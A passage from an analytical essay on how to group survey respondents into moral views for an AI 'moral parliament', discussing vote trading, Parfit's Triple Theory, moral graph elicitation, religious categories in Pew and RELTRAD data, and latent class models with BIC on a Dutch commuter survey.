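| 30 | +10 | −1 |
| 30 | −1 | +10 |
| 40 | −1 | −1 |

If people vote on each limit separately, both fail by 70 to 30. If the 30 who care about animals and the 30 who care about embryos support each other's limits, both pass by 60 to 40, and each person in the two groups gains 9 points by their own reckoning. A moral parliament is supposed to allow this kind of exchange, though it is not obviously fair to the remaining 40, who lose a little on both issues.

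Now suppose the surveyor groups people only by their verdict on animal experiments, with 30 in favour and 70 against. Some of the 70 would gladly trade their vote for limits on embryo research, while others oppose those limits. A single delegation for all 70 has no clear instructions about embryo research, so it has nothing definite to offer or ask for. The surveyor also regroups people before the vote on embryo research, so no delegation from the first vote remains to keep a promise.

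Grouping people by their verdicts on a fixed set of decisions would partly solve the problem of very small groups. Two yes-or-no decisions require at most four groups, and three at most eight. But a parliament that bargained over ten such decisions could need 1,024 groups, many of which could again be very small. The surveyor can choose how many decisions to include, but each one that delegates can trade over may divide the groups further.

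### The same reasons

Two respondents may both think a doctor should never lie to a patient, one because lying would eventually make patients distrust doctors, and the other because patients have a right to the truth. They agree about ordinary cases but may disagree about a lie that nobody could ever discover. Asking for their reasons could reveal this difference without a questionnaire that covers every possible lie.

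Philosophers have argued about whether reasons matter even when two theories agree on everything. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival traditions support the same principles:

1. Kantians should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws.
2. Rule consequentialists should follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit argued that these are the same principles, because everyone has strong impartial reasons to want things to go best and no personal reason outweighs them.
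3. Contractualists should follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit thought that these, too, are very likely to be the only principles that everyone could rationally will.

Each step is controversial. Thomas Scanlon, whose contractualism Parfit was adapting, objected that Parfit's Kantianism has little to do with Kant, because it starts from reasons and derives what is rational from them, whereas Kant started from rationality. Other critics deny that impartial reasons always carry so much weight.

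Even if the argument succeeds, it is unclear whether Parfit has found one theory or three. He described the three traditions as "climbing the same mountain on different sides", which suggests three theories that converge. But he also combined them into a single Triple Theory, on which an act is wrong exactly when principles with all three features forbid it.

In 2017, Franz Dietrich and Christian List separated a theory's verdicts about which acts are permissible from its account of the reasons for those verdicts. Parfit's Kantian, consequentialist and contractualist hold the same view if the test covers only verdicts, but three different views if it also covers reasons.

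There is a good case for counting these as three views. A consequentialist and a Kantian who agree that a particular lie is wrong still follow different theories, and it's hard to see why agreeing about every act would change that. Parfit himself called the Triple Theory only one-third consequentialist, because it does not appeal to the good results of its principles to explain why we ought to follow them. Many consequentialists would say that this explanation is the whole of their theory.

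The case for counting three groups as one view is stronger if the parliament votes only on acts. If the groups agree about every act, their delegates will vote alike on every motion. The public would learn something about ethics from seeing the groups named separately, but no decision would change. Respondents' reasons still matter in practice because no survey establishes agreement about every act. Respondents who agree on ten questions for different reasons are more likely to disagree about a new question than respondents who also share their reasons.

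A surveyor who groups respondents by their reasons still has to decide how much detail to ask for. All consequentialists appeal to outcomes, but they disagree about whether to judge acts or rules, whether actual or expected consequences matter, and what makes an outcome good. Two answers to each of the first two questions and three to the last would make twelve views. If the surveyor only asks whether outcomes matter, one delegation again has to represent people who want opposite things done. But many respondents would struggle to say which of the twelve views they hold.

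### How moral graph elicitation merges values

Klingefjord and colleagues built a practical method, called moral graph elicitation, for deciding when people share a value. It uses a language model to interview people about what matters to them in particular situations. The researchers tried it with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three contentious questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one came from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The interviewer then asked what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

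The researchers define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second consideration reflects a value. The interviewer summarises each participant's value on a card, with a title and a list of the considerations that make up the value.

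This definition can separate people who use the same word. Of three participants who value honesty, one might pay attention to the strength of the evidence for a claim, another to ways the listener could misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are. Klingefjord and colleagues would make a separate card for each.

The system merges duplicate cards as it goes, starting with an empty pool of standard cards. After each interview, it drafts a card and searches the pool for cards with similar lists of considerations, ignoring the titles. A language model then judges whether any of these expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees that standard card and rates how well it represents what they care about. Otherwise, the system adds the new card to the pool.

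Two cards count as the same only if they meet all four of these conditions:

- Somebody following one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as somebody following the other.
- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captured what they care about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people who produced them would regard any remaining difference as an oversight, and would agree to correct both cards.

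The second and fourth conditions depend on what the participants would accept, which is a sensible way to decide whether a shared label represents someone. But in practice the language model predicts their reactions, and participants check only the card the model matched to theirs. They do not meet the other people on the card to discuss whether a difference is an oversight.

The 500 interviews produced 85 distinct values, or about one for every six people. When asked about the merged cards, 95% of participants said they felt well represented. This is evidence that the system did not often merge people who would object. It is weaker evidence that 85 is the right number, because people whose values should have been merged but weren't would also feel well represented. A system that gave each of the 500 participants a separate card might score higher.

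The order of the interviews could also affect the number of values. Suppose the language model would match card B with both A and C, but would not match A with C. If B enters the pool first, A and C merge into it and there is one value. If A and C enter first, B merges into one of them and there are two. A strict reading of the first condition would prevent this, because two lists that each match a third exactly also match each other. But a language model judging similar wording is unlikely to be that strict.

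People who share a card may also want opposite things done. After one participant's interview, the system drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", which told the chatbot to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant said the card was accurate, "but only with fellow Christians", and explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. A Muslim respondent could approve of the same card only for Muslim users. A parliament that gave the card one delegation would have to decide whether that delegation should support encouraging a Muslim user to follow Islam.

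Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants which of their 85 values are wiser than others in a given context, and favour the values that do best in those comparisons. They assign no seats to the values, and they reject both vote counting and bargaining as ways to choose among them. A surveyor who used their merging method for a parliament would have to add weights, perhaps by counting the people on each card, and record separately what those people wanted done.

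### No theories at all

In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), Jennifer Rose Carr proposes that a person who is uncertain about ethics should divide their credence among hypotheses about how valuable each option is, rather than among theories, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Because the calculation includes no theories, nobody has to decide where one theory ends and another begins. Carr also thinks her proposal avoids comparing units of value between theories.

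Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, accepts that the proposal can work but denies that it works by avoiding theories. He imagines a man who can't decide whether to eat fish because he is torn between the views of the philosophers W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. The man then finds a blog post by Singer and an old manuscript by Ross, each of which sets out the values of the options as a different mathematical function. He could now divide his credence between the two functions without thinking about either philosopher's theory, but he would still have no reason to believe that one unit on Singer's scale is worth one unit on Ross's.

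Aboodi contrasts him with Inti, whose uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. She feels that animal suffering hardly matters compared with human concerns, but she also suspects that this feeling is a prejudice. She first assumes that the feeling is correct and sets the value of eating the fish at 1 and of a morally neutral act at 0. On that scale, going without the fish scores −1. Then she assumes that the feeling is a prejudice and rescores both options in the same unit, keeping her frustration at missing the fish at −1.

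| | Animal suffering hardly matters (50%) | Animal suffering matters as much as human suffering (50%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the fish | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Avoid it | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Inti should avoid the fish. Her comparison is legitimate because she built both columns herself and used one unit throughout. If the columns had come from two strangers, the answer would depend on an unknown exchange rate between their units. Eating scores 2 higher than avoiding in the first column and 5 lower in the second, so eating would have the higher expected value if a unit in the second column were worth less than 0.4 of a unit in the first. Aboodi adds that Inti's comparison would be just as legitimate if she thought of the two columns as theories.

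A surveyor could avoid the theory-individuation problem by following Carr and not grouping respondents. All 1,000 people would score every option from 0 to 10, and the surveyor would add up the scores. The total would be the same however the respondents were divided. But one person's 10 may stand for a mild preference and another's for a conviction they would go to prison for. The respondents cannot do what Inti did, because nobody can hold one unit of value fixed across 1,000 minds.

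The surveyor could normalise the scores by rescaling each person's to the same range or spread. Someone who uses only the scores from 4 to 6 would then have as much influence as someone who uses the whole scale. This is attractive on the representation reading because it treats people equally, but it does not measure how much is at stake for each of them. Gustafsson also argues that two methods of this kind can recommend plans that are worse in expectation according to every theory, as My Favourite Theory can.

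Carr's proposal also suits an individual better than a survey because an individual can consider each new option as it arises. An AI system will face options that no respondent has scored, so its designers need to predict those scores from the ones respondents gave. The obvious way is to find out which respondents are alike or what principles they follow, but then the prediction relies on the groups again, or on something very like them.

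For a parliament that will make decisions for years, grouping respondents by their reasons is probably the best starting point, because reasons are the best guide to cases the questionnaire left out. The surveyor should then divide any group whose members disagree about a decision the system is likely to face.

| Test for the same view | Resulting grain | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in every case one might face | Very fine, with nearly one view per respondent | A view with 2% can defeat 98 others that agree with one another, if the largest group decides |
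| Scores comparable on a common scale | Coarse if the surveyor can match the scales, very fine if not | There may be no principled way to match them |
| Same verdict on the decision at hand | Coarse, with one group for each ranking of the options | The list changes with each decision, so delegates can't trade votes |
| Same reasons | As fine as the surveyor's questions about reasons | People with the same broad reasons can want opposite things done |
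| Same considerations, as in moral graph elicitation | Medium, with 85 values from 500 people | A shared card can hide opposite verdicts |
| No theories, only scores for options | No groups, with one set of scores per respondent | Different people's scores have no common unit |

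## Group by religion or by denomination

Few questionnaires record people's reasons for their moral views, but nearly every large survey records their religion. A surveyor could therefore group respondents by their own religious labels, and would only have to choose how specific the labels should be.

### Religion, tradition and denomination

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 36,908 adults for its latest Religious Landscape Study from July 2023 to March 2024. *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of American adults are Christian, 29% have no religion and 7% belong to another religion. Protestant respondents also named a family of denominations, such as Baptist or Methodist, and then a particular denomination, such as the Southern Baptist Convention.

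Pew uses denomination to place each Protestant in one of three traditions. Evangelical churches emphasise conversion and teach that personal acceptance of Jesus is the only way to salvation. Mainline churches have a less exclusive view of salvation and emphasise social reform more. Slavery and segregation shaped the historically Black churches.

However, 36% of Protestants gave an answer that was too vague to place, such as "just a Baptist". Pew sorted them by race, by whether they call themselves born-again or evangelical, or by both. A Black respondent who is "just a Baptist" goes into the historically Black tradition. Anyone else who says this counts as evangelical if born-again and mainline if not. Pew therefore partly inferred these respondents' traditions, and two people who described their church in the same words could end up in different delegations because of their race.

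The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, has a shorter list. Its 2017–2022 questionnaire had four codes for Christians (Roman Catholic, Protestant, Orthodox and other Christian) and one each for Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and Jews, although national teams could record finer categories.

### RELTRAD and its critics

Many American sociologists use RELTRAD (short for "religious tradition"), a scheme that Steensland, Park and colleagues (2000) designed for the US General Social Survey in *The Measure of American Religion*. Its seven categories are evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Black Protestant, Catholic, Jewish, other and unaffiliated. Steensland and colleagues sorted denominations by their creeds and by their membership of bodies such as the National Association of Evangelicals.

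They wanted to replace an older scheme that classed everyone as fundamentalist, moderate or liberal. It counted Catholics as moderates, and Jews and people with no religion as liberals. After allowing for race, income and other characteristics, fundamentalists looked the most Republican of the three groups and moderates the most Democratic.

Some researchers applied the same three labels only to Protestants and gave everyone else separate categories. Liberal Protestants then looked the most Republican of the three groups, and fundamentalists the least. When RELTRAD put Black Protestants in their own category, evangelical and mainline Protestants no longer differed significantly. The respondents were almost the same each time, so the party a surveyor assigned to a conservative Protestant delegate would have depended on the scheme.

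RELTRAD leaves some Protestants who name no denomination unclassified. The General Social Survey did not distinguish members of independent churches from people who gave no further details. Steensland and colleagues counted those who attended church about once a month or more as evangelicals, because they had similar attitudes, and dropped the rest. Djupe (2019) found that the unclassified share had grown from 2% of the sample around 1970 to 6.5% in 2018, four times the share of Jews. At the 2018 rate, 65 people in a survey of 1,000 would have no delegate. Dropping these Protestants probably also makes Protestants look more conservative than they are, because Americans who seldom attend services are more likely to support legal abortion. *21st Century RELTRAD*, a conference paper from August 2026, revises the scheme to include all nondenominational Protestants, however often they attend.

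Researchers also disagree about who counts as an evangelical. According to Woodberry (2012), one of RELTRAD's designers, evangelicals appear less educated when scholars identify them by a literal belief in the Bible than when scholars rely on what people call themselves. RELTRAD's figures fall in between. Hackett and Smith (2018) conclude that the right way to combine detailed religious identities depends on the research question, and that a project may need its own method. For a parliament, the relevant question is whether people with the same label want the same things done.

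### How well one Christian delegation would represent Christians

These are Smith and colleagues' figures for three moral questions. The margin of error for the full sample is 0.8 percentage points, and it is larger for each group.

| Group | Share of US adults | Society should accept homosexuality | Favour legal same-sex marriage | Abortion should be legal in most or all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
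| All Christians | 62% | 57% | 55% | 52% |
| Evangelical Protestant | 23% | 36% | 36% | 33% |
| Mainline Protestant | 11% | 72% | 71% | 69% |
| Historically Black Protestant | 5% | 61% | 56% | 72% |
| Catholic | 19% | 74% | 70% | 59% |
| Orthodox Christian | 1% | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Latter-day Saint (Mormon) | 2% | 46% | 41% | 31% |
| Jewish | 2% | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| Muslim | 1% | 41% | 43% | 57% |
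| Hindu | 1% | 78% | 88% | 82% |
| No religion | 29% | 87% | 88% | 85% |

A single Christian delegation that followed its members' majority would narrowly support legal abortion, although about two-thirds of evangelicals and Latter-day Saints oppose it. No Christian tradition in the table is within six points of the Christian average on that question. Weighted by size, the traditions typically differ from the average by about 15 points on abortion and 17 on accepting homosexuality.

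Which traditions are more liberal also depends on the question. Members of historically Black churches are more likely than Catholics to support legal abortion (72% to 59%) but less likely to accept homosexuality (61% to 74%). Grouping traditions by their answers to one of these questions could easily misrepresent their views on the other.

PRRI's *Mapping Abortion Views Across the 50 States* (2026), based on interviews with more than 22,000 adults in 2025, found a similar spread using different categories. Support for legal abortion was 27% among white evangelical Protestants, 40% among Hispanic Protestants, 65% among white mainline Protestants and 70% among Black Protestants. PRRI, a research institute that studies religion and politics, divides Protestants by ethnicity more than Pew does. Pew's evangelical category includes many Hispanic Protestants, so a delegate for Pew's evangelicals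 would represent a somewhat different group from a delegate for PRRI's.

Separating the traditions helps less than the table might suggest, because people within each tradition also disagree. On Pew's figures, two randomly chosen Christians would give different answers about accepting homosexuality 49% of the time, or 43% of the time if they came from the same tradition. For abortion, the figures are 50% and 45%. These calculations count people who gave no answer with those who said no. In Steensland and colleagues' analysis of data from 1984 to 1998, RELTRAD categories, together with age, race, education, income and a few other characteristics, accounted for only 11% of the variation in attitudes to abortion and 22% in attitudes to sexual morality.

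Grouping respondents by denomination can help in some cases. In 2014, according to Pew Research Center, 63% of evangelicals thought abortion should be illegal in most or all cases. That average is close to the 66% among Southern Baptists, but further from the 71% among members of the Assemblies of God and the 77% among members of the Church of God based in Cleveland, Tennessee. The mainline average describes Episcopalians poorly. According to The Aquila Report, which republished the Pew figures, 79% of Episcopalians supported legal abortion, compared with 60% of the mainline tradition as a whole.

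### Evangelicals are closer to Muslims than to mainline Protestants

The figures for evangelicals contradict the assumption behind merging denominations into religions, which is that people who share a religion have more in common morally than people who don't. On accepting homosexuality, evangelicals are 5 points from Muslims and 36 from mainline Protestants. On same-sex marriage, the gaps are 7 and 35 points. Few Muslims took part, so their figures are less certain, but even an error of 10 points would not reverse either comparison.

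| Question | Gap between evangelicals and Muslims | Gap between evangelicals and mainline Protestants | Gap between Muslims and mainline Protestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept homosexuality | 5 | 36 | 31 |
| Favour same-sex marriage | 7 | 35 | 28 |
| Abortion legal in most or all cases | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Greater acceptance of transgender people is a change for the worse | 16 | 27 | 11 |

On all four questions, evangelicals are closer to Muslims than to mainline Protestants. Giving the two groups one delegation would still be a mistake, because Muslims are closer to mainline Protestants than to evangelicals on the last two questions. Evangelicals and Muslims are also far apart in politics more generally: 59% of evangelicals call themselves conservative, compared with 18% of Muslims. If the parliament allows bargaining, separate delegations could cooperate on marriage and oppose each other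 on abortion.

These alliances can also change. In 2007, support for legal abortion was 33% among evangelicals, 48% among Catholics and 62% among mainline Protestants, so Catholics were about halfway between the other two groups. By 2023–24, Catholics were 26 points from evangelicals and only 10 from mainline Protestants. A surveyor who had merged groups using the 2007 figures would have needed to recheck the grouping.

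### Codebooks that divide some religions more than others

Pew lists Quakers separately among Protestant families, though they make up less than 0.3% of American adults. Muslims make up 1.2% and have a single row in the main tables. This division suits a study of a mostly Christian country, but a global parliament that reused the World Values Survey's main codes for religion would put about two billion Muslims, from Indonesia to Morocco, in one group.

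The problem is worse in RELTRAD's "other" category, which combines Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses, Muslims, Hindus and Unitarians. In PRRI's survey, support for legal abortion was 21% among Jehovah's Witnesses and 89% among Unitarian Universalists, the lowest and highest figures for any religious group. Steensland and colleagues found that the "other" category had almost the same average attitude to abortion as Catholics, after controlling for other characteristics. A delegation assigned that average could hold a position that hardly any of its members share.

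Uneven coding can also determine which group is the largest. If Pew's respondents are grouped by religion, Christians are the largest group. If Christians are divided into traditions but people with no religion are kept together, those with no religion are the largest, at 29%. If atheists, agnostics and people who are "nothing in particular" are then separated, evangelicals are the largest, at 23%. The effects of any rule that gives extra power to large groups, or a guaranteed seat to each group, will therefore depend on how the codebook divides each religion.

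A surveyor can partly correct this by applying the same rule to every religion. The rule would divide a group when its members disagree by more than a set amount about decisions the AI system will face and each branch has enough respondents to measure. Some datasets have already fixed the worst cases. For example, the dataset on Social Explorer extends RELTRAD with separate categories for Muslims, Orthodox Christians and Jews.

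Small samples make it hard to apply the rule fairly. PRRI's abortion figures for Muslims and Hindus rest on 91 and 88 respondents. With 91 people, the margin of error is at least 10 points, and splitting them into two equal branches would raise it to about 15 points for each branch. A margin of 5 points takes about 385 people. An ordinary random sample would need about 32,000 respondents to include that many American Muslims, or 64,000 to include that many from each of two equal branches. Interviewing extra people from small religions is cheaper. Their answers can then be weighted down to match their religion's share of the population, so the extra interviews make the estimate of the group's views more precise without giving it more seats.

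### Members who do not share the doctrine

The Catholic Church condemns abortion, but 59% of American Catholics think it should be legal in most or all cases. A simulated Catholic delegate who argued from the catechism would oppose what most of the people it represents want. A religious label shows which community someone identifies with, but people can belong to a church for reasons of family, habit or faith without accepting everything it teaches about ethics.

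The pattern is clearer if we separate people by how much religion matters to them. The following figures show support for legal abortion in most or all cases in 2014, with the number of respondents in brackets. They come from Pew Research Center's *Views about abortion* and a Pew breakdown for people who call religion very important in their lives.

| Group | All members | Members who call religion very important |
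|---|---|---|
| Catholic | 48% (7,202) | 36% (4,220) |
| Mainline Protestant | 60% (6,083) | 50% (3,317) |
| Evangelical Protestant | 33% (8,593) | 27% (6,904) |
| Historically Black Protestant | 52% (1,916) | 49% (1,641) |
| Jewish | 83% (847) | 66% (279) |

Support among the other Catholics, calculated from the Catholic figures, was roughly 65%. The two groups of Catholics therefore differed by about 29 points, slightly more than the 27-point gap between evangelicals and mainline Protestants in the same year. Deseret News quotes a Pew report in which only 41% of Catholics said religion was important in shaping their views on abortion.

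Attendance is also a good predictor. In PRRI's survey, 32% of people who attend services at least weekly support legal abortion, compared with 76% of those who seldom or never attend. But religiousness predicts some groups' views better than others'. Smith and colleagues scored people on prayer, attendance, belief in God and the importance of religion. Opposition to legal abortion rises from 8% among the least religious white Americans to 72% among the most religious, but only from 10% to 31% among Black Americans.

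The simplest remedy is to ask about the moral questions directly and base each delegate's instructions on members' answers instead of official doctrine. The surveyor can also ask how much religion affects a respondent's moral views, and divide a denomination if the answers differ enough. Reformed Journal's *Religious Categories Reimagined* (2018) describes how Pew itself tried grouping Americans that year without relying on how they identify themselves. How devout someone is can help the surveyor decide which group to put them in, but on the representation reading it shouldn't affect how much they count.

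### People with no religion, or more than one

Americans with no religion now outnumber either evangelicals or Catholics. Pew's category includes atheists (5% of adults), agnostics (6%) and people whose religion is "nothing in particular" (19%). They agree with each other about abortion more than Christians do, and 85% favour keeping it legal, so giving them one delegation might seem reasonable.

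Some people who describe their religion as "nothing in particular" are still religious. Among the 826 unaffiliated people who told Pew in 2014 that religion was very important in their lives, only 43% supported legal abortion, compared with 73% of all unaffiliated people. The unaffiliated also differ politically, with 67% of atheists calling themselves liberal but only 31% of people who are nothing in particular. Nor does the unaffiliated category distinguish utilitarians from believers in absolute rights, because neither view is a religion. Grouping everyone by religion may therefore reveal almost nothing about the moral views of the three in ten Americans with no affiliation, even if it reveals a lot about how Baptists differ from Methodists.

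People with several religious identities are hard to assign to one group. Pew puts respondents who say they are both Protestant and Catholic into "other Christian", along with Messianic Jews and Christian Scientists. The category is only 1% of adults, but its members may have little in common. Pew's main question asks for a person's present religion, so someone who is Jewish by family and culture but answers "nothing in particular" counts as having no religion.

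Surveyors can let respondents choose more than one label and divide their weight between the groups. They can also offer secular moral outlooks alongside religions, and should keep anyone who fits no category as an individual delegate instead of dropping them. These measures won't help much if the labels are the only information about what respondents want. Someone who ticks both "Catholic" and "Buddhist" may agree with Catholics about euthanasia and with Buddhists about eating animals, so splitting their vote evenly between the two delegations would misrepresent them on both issues.

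### The case for labels

Religious labels are worth keeping even if they predict moral opinions badly, because people recognise themselves in them. A Methodist can find the Methodist delegation, read what its delegate said, and object that Methodists don't believe that. Other Methodists can join the complaint or dispute it. If a statistical model had put the same person in the third of five latent classes, they would find it much harder to tell whether the delegate represented the group accurately, and would have no existing community to ask.

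If a developer tells people who lost a vote that their opinions counted equally, the developer should give them a way to check. Letting respondents pick their denomination from a list also limits how much a surveyor can label them without their agreement. The scheme that RELTRAD replaced classified more than 30% of Americans as "fundamentalists", a name that Steensland and colleagues thought many of them would reject.

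The argument works best for religions and denominations, because people use these names for themselves. It is weaker for traditions, because scholars invented much of the boundary between evangelical and mainline churches, and some members of mainline churches may never have heard the word "mainline". Traditions still describe moral disagreement among Christians much better than the single label "Christian" does. Any right to object to how a delegate represents a group has to belong to the group's members. Its official leaders may be the first to object, and on abortion the Catholic bishops would ask for something that most American Catholics don't want.

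A surveyor could get most of the benefit of religious labels by using them to report on the parliament instead of to form its groups. The surveyor would group respondents by what they want done, then publish which groups the members of each religion and denomination ended up in. Catholics could then see, for example, that 59% of them were placed with delegates who support legal abortion, and could object if they thought the survey had misrepresented them.

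## Group respondents by their answers and choose the number of groups

To group respondents by what they want done, the surveyor has to find out which respondents gave similar answers. Surveyors use statistical software for this because 1,000 questionnaires are too many to compare by hand. Two common methods are latent class models and k-means clustering. Either can divide the same respondents into two groups or twenty, so the surveyor has to choose the number.

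### How the two methods work

A latent class model assumes that each respondent belongs to one of a few classes and that everyone in a class has the same preferences. Members of a class can still answer differently, because the model treats each answer as partly random. The surveyor picks a number of classes, and the software typically takes these steps:

1. Start with a guess about each class's share of the population and its preferences.
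2. For each respondent, calculate how likely a member of each class would be to give those answers, and use this to calculate the respondent's probability of belonging to each class.
3. Update the guesses. A class's new share is the average of all the respondents' probabilities of belonging to it. Its new preferences are the ones that best fit the answers, with likely members counting for more than unlikely ones.
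4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The formula for step 2 is

P(t | answers) = P(t) × Lₜ / Σ P(s) × Lₛ

where P(t) is the share of class *t*, Lₜ is the probability that a member of class *t* would give exactly these answers, and the sum runs over all the classes.

K-means clustering is simpler than a latent class model. It treats each respondent's answers as the coordinates of a point. The software places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each respondent to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Each respondent belongs to exactly one group, and a group's share is the proportion of respondents in it. Someone almost halfway between two groups is assigned entirely to the slightly nearer one, whereas a latent class model would give them a probability of about one half of belonging to each.

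These probabilities measure the surveyor's uncertainty about which class a respondent fits, not the respondent's own moral uncertainty. Someone with no moral doubts may fit two classes equally well. It is a mistake to assign everyone to their most probable class before counting. If 100 respondents each have a 60% probability of belonging to one class and a 40% probability of belonging to another, the model's shares are 60% and 40%, but assigning everyone to their most probable class would make them 100% and 0%.

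### Ninety-nine commuters and sixteen policies

Martinho and colleagues fitted a latent class model to data from *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018), which investigates whether people resist trading lives for money or time. In February 2017, 99 Dutch people who commuted by car at least three times a week filled in an online survey. Each of them supported or opposed 16 transport policies, which gives 1,584 choices. Every policy would raise or lower car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes per working day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. The 16 policies cover every combination of these increases and decreases.

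Martinho and colleagues describe a class's preferences with one weight for each consequence. The class's score for a policy, which they call its utility, is

V = β(tax) × x(tax) + β(time) × x(time) + β(injuries) × x(injuries) + β(deaths) × x(deaths)

where each β is a weight and each x is 1 if the policy raises that quantity and −1 if it lowers it. A further constant, *c*, measures how inclined the class is to oppose policies in general. A member of the class supports a policy with probability 1/(1 + e^−(V − c)). These are the estimates for three classes:

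| | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Weight on car tax | −2.56 | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| Weight on travel time | −0.12 | −0.33 | −1.72 |
| Weight on serious injuries | −0.21 | −1.92 | −0.75 |
| Weight on deaths | −0.56 | −1.41 | −0.36 |
| Constant for opposing policies | −0.52 | 1.52 | 1.24 |

The researchers chose the groups' names. The Financially-driven care about car tax, and their other weights could easily be zero. The Want-it-all's care about everything, especially safety, and the Efficient care most about travel time. The weights depend on the size of the changes in the survey. For example, the Want-it-all's put more weight on 100 serious injuries than on 5 deaths, but they treat one death as about as bad as 15 serious injuries.

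Two answers are enough to show how membership probabilities work. Suppose a respondent supports a policy that would cut tax and travel time but cause more injuries and deaths. A second policy would cut tax and make the other three things worse. The published estimates imply these probabilities:

| | Financially-driven | Want-it-all's | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | 14% | 65% | 22% |
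| After supporting the first policy | 46% | 7% | 47% |
| After also supporting the second | 95% | under 1% | 5% |
| After opposing the second instead | 8% | 12% | 80% |

The three classes also predict the survey results better than a single class does. In the data from Chorus and colleagues, 29% of respondents supported the first of these policies. The three-class estimates imply 27%, while a one-class model predicts 21%.

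Martinho and colleagues treat each class's weights as a moral theory, though they don't match the classes to named theories such as deontology. It's debatable whether all three are moral views. Car tax and travel time affect the respondents personally, so a wish to lower them may be self-interest. A parliament that used these classes would give 14% of its seats to people who mainly want lower car tax. A surveyor who wants moral views has to ask for them, for instance with a question about what the government ought to do for people in general.

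The shares are also rough. About 14 of the 99 respondents are Financially-driven and 21 are Efficient. Given the standard errors, the Efficient class could be from 0.7 to 3.6 times as large as the Financially-driven one, so the survey doesn't establish which should have more seats.

### Three classes or four

Adding a class never makes the best fit worse, because a larger model can always reproduce a smaller one by giving two classes the same preferences. The surveyor therefore needs a rule for when the improvement is large enough. Many use the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

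BIC = k × ln N − 2 × ln L

L is the likelihood, the probability of all the observed answers according to the fitted model. k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and N is the number of observations. A lower BIC is better. A better fit lowers it, and each extra estimated quantity raises it by ln N.

Each class in the commuter model has four weights and a constant, and each class after the first also has a share, so adding a class means estimating six more parameters. Martinho and colleagues fitted one to four classes and set N to 1,584, the number of choices. The last column shows their results recalculated with N set to 99, the number of respondents.

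| Classes | k | ln L | BIC with 1,584 choices | BIC with 99 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −721.2 | 1,479.3 | 1,465.4 |
| 2 | 11 | −659.6 | 1,400.3 | 1,369.8 |
| 3 | 17 | −622.1 | 1,369.5 | 1,322.4 |
| 4 | 23 | −595.8 | 1,361.0 | 1,297.2 |

The BIC was still falling at four classes, so by this rule the best number was four or more. Martinho and colleagues kept three because they thought four or more would be too many to interpret meaningfully.

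Counting respondents increases the advantage of four classes over three from about 8.5 points to 25. This way of counting makes sense because one commuter's 16 choices provide much less information about how the population divides than single choices from 16 different people would.

Martinho and colleagues support their decision with a second rule, which is to stop adding classes when the next one improves the log-likelihood by 4% or less of the one-class figure. The fourth class improves it by 3.7%, so it fails. But the same improvement is 4.2% of the three-class figure, so the fourth class would pass with that baseline. Neither the 4% threshold nor the choice of baseline has an obvious justification.

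They also argue in their conclusion that statistical criteria can help a designer choose the best number of classes, and that adding classes beyond "a handful" will eventually stop being worthwhile. That may be true, but their figures don't reach that point. Ease of understanding is a legitimate reason to prefer three classes, especially if the public will have to scrutinise the delegates, but it isn't evidence that there are three views among the commuters.

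The published results don't show what the fourth class would have changed. Martinho and colleagues give detailed estimates for one and three classes in their supplement, but none for four. Martins Martinho Bessa (2022), the lead researcher, repeats the study in her dissertation, *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, and also leaves them out. The omission matters because the Want-it-all's make up 65% of the population in the three-class model and would win every majority vote. They might lose that majority if the fourth class came mostly from their members. Another researcher could fit the four-class model, because the survey answers are public in the *Taboo trade off aversion Dataset* that Chorus, Pudane and colleagues (2018) deposited.

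The number of groups the BIC selects also depends on how many people take part. If a larger survey produced the same mix of answers, the improvement in fit from adding groups would grow in proportion to the number of respondents, but the penalty would grow only with the logarithm of that number.

| Respondents | Choices | Advantage of four classes over three, in BIC points |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 792 | −13.7 (three classes win) |
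| 99 | 1,584 | 8.5 |
| 198 | 3,168 | 57.1 |

With half the respondents, the BIC would have favoured three classes over four. The BIC estimates how many classes the data can support, and that number usually rises with sample size. It can't determine how many moral views a population holds, because that also depends on how finely one wants to distinguish them.

### Why the classes changed only 85 decisions in 5,000

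Martinho and colleagues then compared two imaginary AI systems, one using the one-class model and the other using the three-class model, with the classes' scores weighted by population share and added up. They generated 5,000 random pairs of policies, with each consequence anywhere between the survey's two extremes. The systems chose differently in 85 pairs, or 1.7%.

The classes do disagree, even though the systems agree so often. The rank correlations that Martinho and colleagues report imply that any two classes rank about a quarter of the possible pairs of the original 16 policies in opposite orders. The systems' agreement comes from the decision rule. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the consequences, and the system takes a weighted sum of those scores, so it gives the same result as a single class with the average of the three sets of weights.

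| | Tax | Time | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class model | −0.98 | −0.52 | −1.11 | −0.79 |
| Average of the three classes, weighted by share | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.43 | −1.07 |
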